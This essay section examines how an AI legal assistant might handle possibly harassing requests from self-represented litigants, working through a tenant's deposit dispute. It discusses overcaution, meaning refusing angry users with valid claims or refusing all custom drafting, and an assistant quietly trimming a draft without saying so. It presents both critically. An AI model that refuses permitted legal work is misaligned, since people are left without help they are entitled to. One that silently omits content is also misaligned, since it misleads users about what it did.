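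A frank assessment of a claim can harm a sincere user if the assistant is wrong. A tenant may drop a good claim because the assistant underrated a text message as evidence, without anyone discovering the mistake. The assistant should therefore explain its reasons, separate what it knows about the law from what it is guessing about the evidence, and tell the user where she can check its assessment.

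### Explaining finality, costs and penalties

A user who wants to return to a decided matter, or who is filing heavily, needs to know the risks. The assistant can explain that a judgment or settlement has closed the claim, that one way to challenge the outcome remains available until a certain date, or that a judge can penalise a motion whose only purpose is delay. Either sign is enough to justify this explanation, which may save a sincere person a wasted filing fee and may deter a harasser who had assumed that motions carried no penalty.

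An assistant's explanation of who pays legal fees has to fit the place and the case. In England, the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. In most American cases, each side pays its own lawyer unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, but many leases require the loser to pay the winner's fees. A general warning that "you may have to pay the other side's legal fees" could scare a tenant in one state away from a claim that carries little risk, while a tenant in another state could ignore the warning even though her lease contains such a term.

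Tone also matters, because participants in the study by Tang and colleagues often took a refusal as a sign that they had done something wrong. They preferred wording that attributed the limit to the system. When warning about penalties, the assistant can describe the rule and the document rather than the user: "A judge may see this motion as a repeat of the one she denied in May."

### Helping with only part of a request

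A single request can have both proper and improper parts. In a deposit dispute over carpet damage, a tenant may send a draft complaint that asks for $1,800 and includes a page about the landlord's affair. The assistant can write up the deposit claim, leave out the affair and explain why. The draft itself is enough to show that the page doesn't belong, because the affair can't help prove who damaged the carpet. Leaving out the affair spares the landlord and his family some embarrassment and probably gives the tenant a better complaint.

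The assistant may leave out something important. If the tenant also complains that the landlord kept letting himself in at night, this may sound like more abuse aimed at the landlord, but it could be a separate legal claim. Omissions can be permanent, since a defendant in federal court who leaves certain defences out of his first response, such as improper delivery of the lawsuit papers, usually loses them for good. An assistant that quietly trims a draft can do more harm than one that refuses openly, because the user doesn't know that anything is missing.

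A participant in the mental health study made a similar point about "soft" refusals, in which a chatbot changes the subject while appearing to continue the conversation. She had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell when they happened. In September 2025, OpenAI moved its models' refusal style towards what it calls "safe completion" to make answers near a safety limit more helpful and transparent. To be transparent when helping with court papers, an assistant should tell the user exactly what it left out.

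### Declining one document, or the whole matter

An assistant should decline to write a document when the user has said its purpose is to burden or embarrass, or when the document can no longer achieve anything else. In an example of the second case, Dela Torre demanded medical proof from a lawyer after the judge had already granted the lawyer extra time. Declining spares the opponent from having to answer, at least if the user can't or won't write the document himself.

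Repeating a denied motion can look like harassment even when it has a legitimate purpose. In a federal jury trial, a party who asks the judge to rule that the evidence is too weak, and is refused, normally has to make the same request again after the verdict to preserve that argument for appeal. He may well expect to be refused again. An assistant that declined to help with every motion a judge had already denied would keep him from preserving the argument, so it should ask what the repeated motion is for.

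Declining the whole matter requires much more than this. The user must have made it clear that the entire case exists to impose a burden, and there should be no real remedy left to protect. A tenant meets both conditions if his landlord has returned the full deposit and he says he is suing to make the landlord hire a lawyer. So does a man who says that his groundless suit will force his former wife to see him. Refusing prevents the most harm in such cases, because any document the assistant drafted would help impose the burden.

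Refusing to help is the response that can do the most harm if the assistant has misread a bitter joke. An assistant that refuses should therefore give its reason and let the user answer, as in *De Long*, and tell the user about any deadline they face. Lawyers who withdraw under Rule 1.16 have to protect their clients in much the same way.

A vague referral isn't enough. One of the sample answers that the University of Washington prepared for research on AI and legal questions is a refusal with advice to speak to a trained professional. A participant in the mental health study felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, as if he hadn't thought of it. Someone who has already tried to hire a lawyer will get more from the name of the local legal aid office or the court's self-help centre.

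Two groups need different treatment. A person under a filing restriction can usually ask a judge for permission to file, so an assistant can decline to draft the forbidden lawsuit and still help him apply. A defendant didn't choose to be in court, and he loses by default if he doesn't respond. Even if he sounds spiteful, the assistant should help with an honest response and decline only the parts that serve no purpose in his defence.

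### One conversation in five messages

Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord stole my $1,800 deposit. I want to destroy him. Write the lawsuit." The second sentence is hostile but ambiguous, and a tenant who wanted only his money back would need the same complaint. The assistant should start on the draft and ask what evidence he has and what result he would accept. Refusing such requests would turn away many angry people with ordinary claims.

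In his second message, the tenant says he has no photographs but has one text in which the landlord wrote that the apartment looked fine. He wants to demand $50,000 from the landlord "so he panics". The assistant can tell him that the text is useful but may not be enough, that his state might allow two or three times the deposit if the landlord kept it in bad faith, and that demanding $50,000 would probably make the judge take him less seriously. It can then draft the complaint for an amount the law could support. The wish to cause panic is a mild sign of harassing intent, but people without lawyers often choose large numbers because they don't know what a claim is worth.

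Two months later he returns to the same chat. The landlord has offered $1,200, and the tenant writes, "He can choke on it. What else can I file?" This is more worrying because he now wants to file something without knowing what it is for. The assistant should explain that $1,200 is a reasonable offer for a claim with his evidence, describe what would happen if he refused it, and ask what offer he would take. He answers, "The full $1,800 and my filing fee, then I'm done." That is a strong reason to believe he is sincere, because a court could award him that sum and he would stop once he got it. The assistant can help him write a counteroffer.

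In his fifth message, he asks for a subpoena to the children's football club where the landlord coaches, demanding every complaint about the landlord. "There won't be anything about the apartment," he adds. "I just want the other parents to wonder why he's in trouble."

The assistant should decline to write this subpoena. The tenant has explained that the records can't help his case and that he wants them to embarrass the landlord, which is the sort of step Rule 4.4(a) forbids lawyers to take. The subpoena would also burden the club and alarm uninvolved parents. The assistant can say so in two sentences, quoting the tenant, and suggest a better target. The landlord claims he paid to have the carpet replaced, so a subpoena to the carpet company for the invoice might show that he never did.

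The assistant should keep helping with the deposit. The tenant has shown that he wants to embarrass the landlord with one document, but his answer about the $1,800 still stands. If the assistant labelled him a harasser and dropped the case over one bad idea he hadn't acted on, he could lose money he may be owed.

Small changes to the fifth message would change the right answer. If he instead asked for the carpet company's invoice and added that he hoped it would humiliate the landlord, the assistant should write the subpoena, because the invoice is evidence regardless of his motive. If he asked for the club's records without explaining why, the assistant should ask what he expected them to prove. He might have a good reason, such as an email in which the landlord told the club he was keeping the deposit to pay for a new boat.

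If the tenant had opened a new chat for each request, the assistant would have had no answer about the $1,800 to compare with the subpoena request. It should still decline the subpoena, but it would know less about whether to trust the other requests.

### The case for leaving abuse to the courts

Some people think the assistant should write the subpoena too, because courts exist to decide what is abusive. Courts hear both sides, can punish misuse, and make decisions that can be appealed, while an assistant decides alone after hearing one person's account. People also have a right to represent themselves, and nobody gave AI companies the power to decide which citizens deserve a well-drafted motion. OpenAI raises a related worry in explaining the Model Spec, saying that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based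 on OpenAI's own view of the social good.

This argument is very strong when the assistant has only a suspicion. It is weaker in the football club example, because the tenant has stated his purpose and the assistant doesn't have to infer it. The assistant also doesn't need a general theory of what is good for society to decline a document because it has no use in the case. OpenAI itself doesn't conclude that models should obey every instruction, since the Spec contains reasons to refuse.

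Courts also tend to act after the harm is done. In federal cases, a clerk gives a self-represented litigant a signed but otherwise blank subpoena form to fill in. No judge has to read it before it reaches the club, whose volunteers must then produce the records or work out how to object. A judge could later penalise the tenant, but the parents would already have heard about the subpoena, and a man fighting over $1,800 may have no money to pay a penalty.

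An assistant can suggest a subpoena, choose which records to demand and offer to draft another motion when the last one fails. Because it supplies ideas and legal skill, its maker has more reason than the maker of a word processor to care what the document is for.

### The case for refusing more often

Others would have assistants do much less, because the opponents of self-represented litigants didn't agree to deal with the filings that easy drafting makes possible. Court clerks generally hand out forms and explain procedures but don't advise people on what to argue. An assistant could likewise give everyone general information but not write custom motions for anyone. It would never have to judge a user's motives, sincere people could still fill in the standard forms, and a harasser could no longer use it to produce ten motions in an evening.

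This proposal is better than refusing everyone who looks suspicious, because it treats all users alike. But it would remove the candid assessment along with the draft. Sadnan Khan, the Aldi worker, would have learned from general information about unfair dismissal that he needed six months' employment, but he needed someone to look at his own dates and tell him that he was three days short. A tenant can't learn from a standard form that her evidence is thin or that she should accept $1,200. Sincere people with weak claims would go on filing them, with less chance of anyone talking them out of it.

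Forms also suit some people much better than others. A harasser who is educated, patient and fluent in English can fill in as many as he likes, while a tenant who struggles to write would have to manage without an assistant's help.

It makes sense for an assistant to refuse more readily when a court has already found harassment, for example when a user uploads a finding that his earlier suits against the same person were harassing.

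A provider could also cap the number of motions it drafts in one case, which would slow a harasser without the provider having to guess his purpose. But the cap would also limit people who need drafts to answer motions. If a man files something against his former wife every week and she has no lawyer, she has to respond every week and would reach the cap about as soon as he did.
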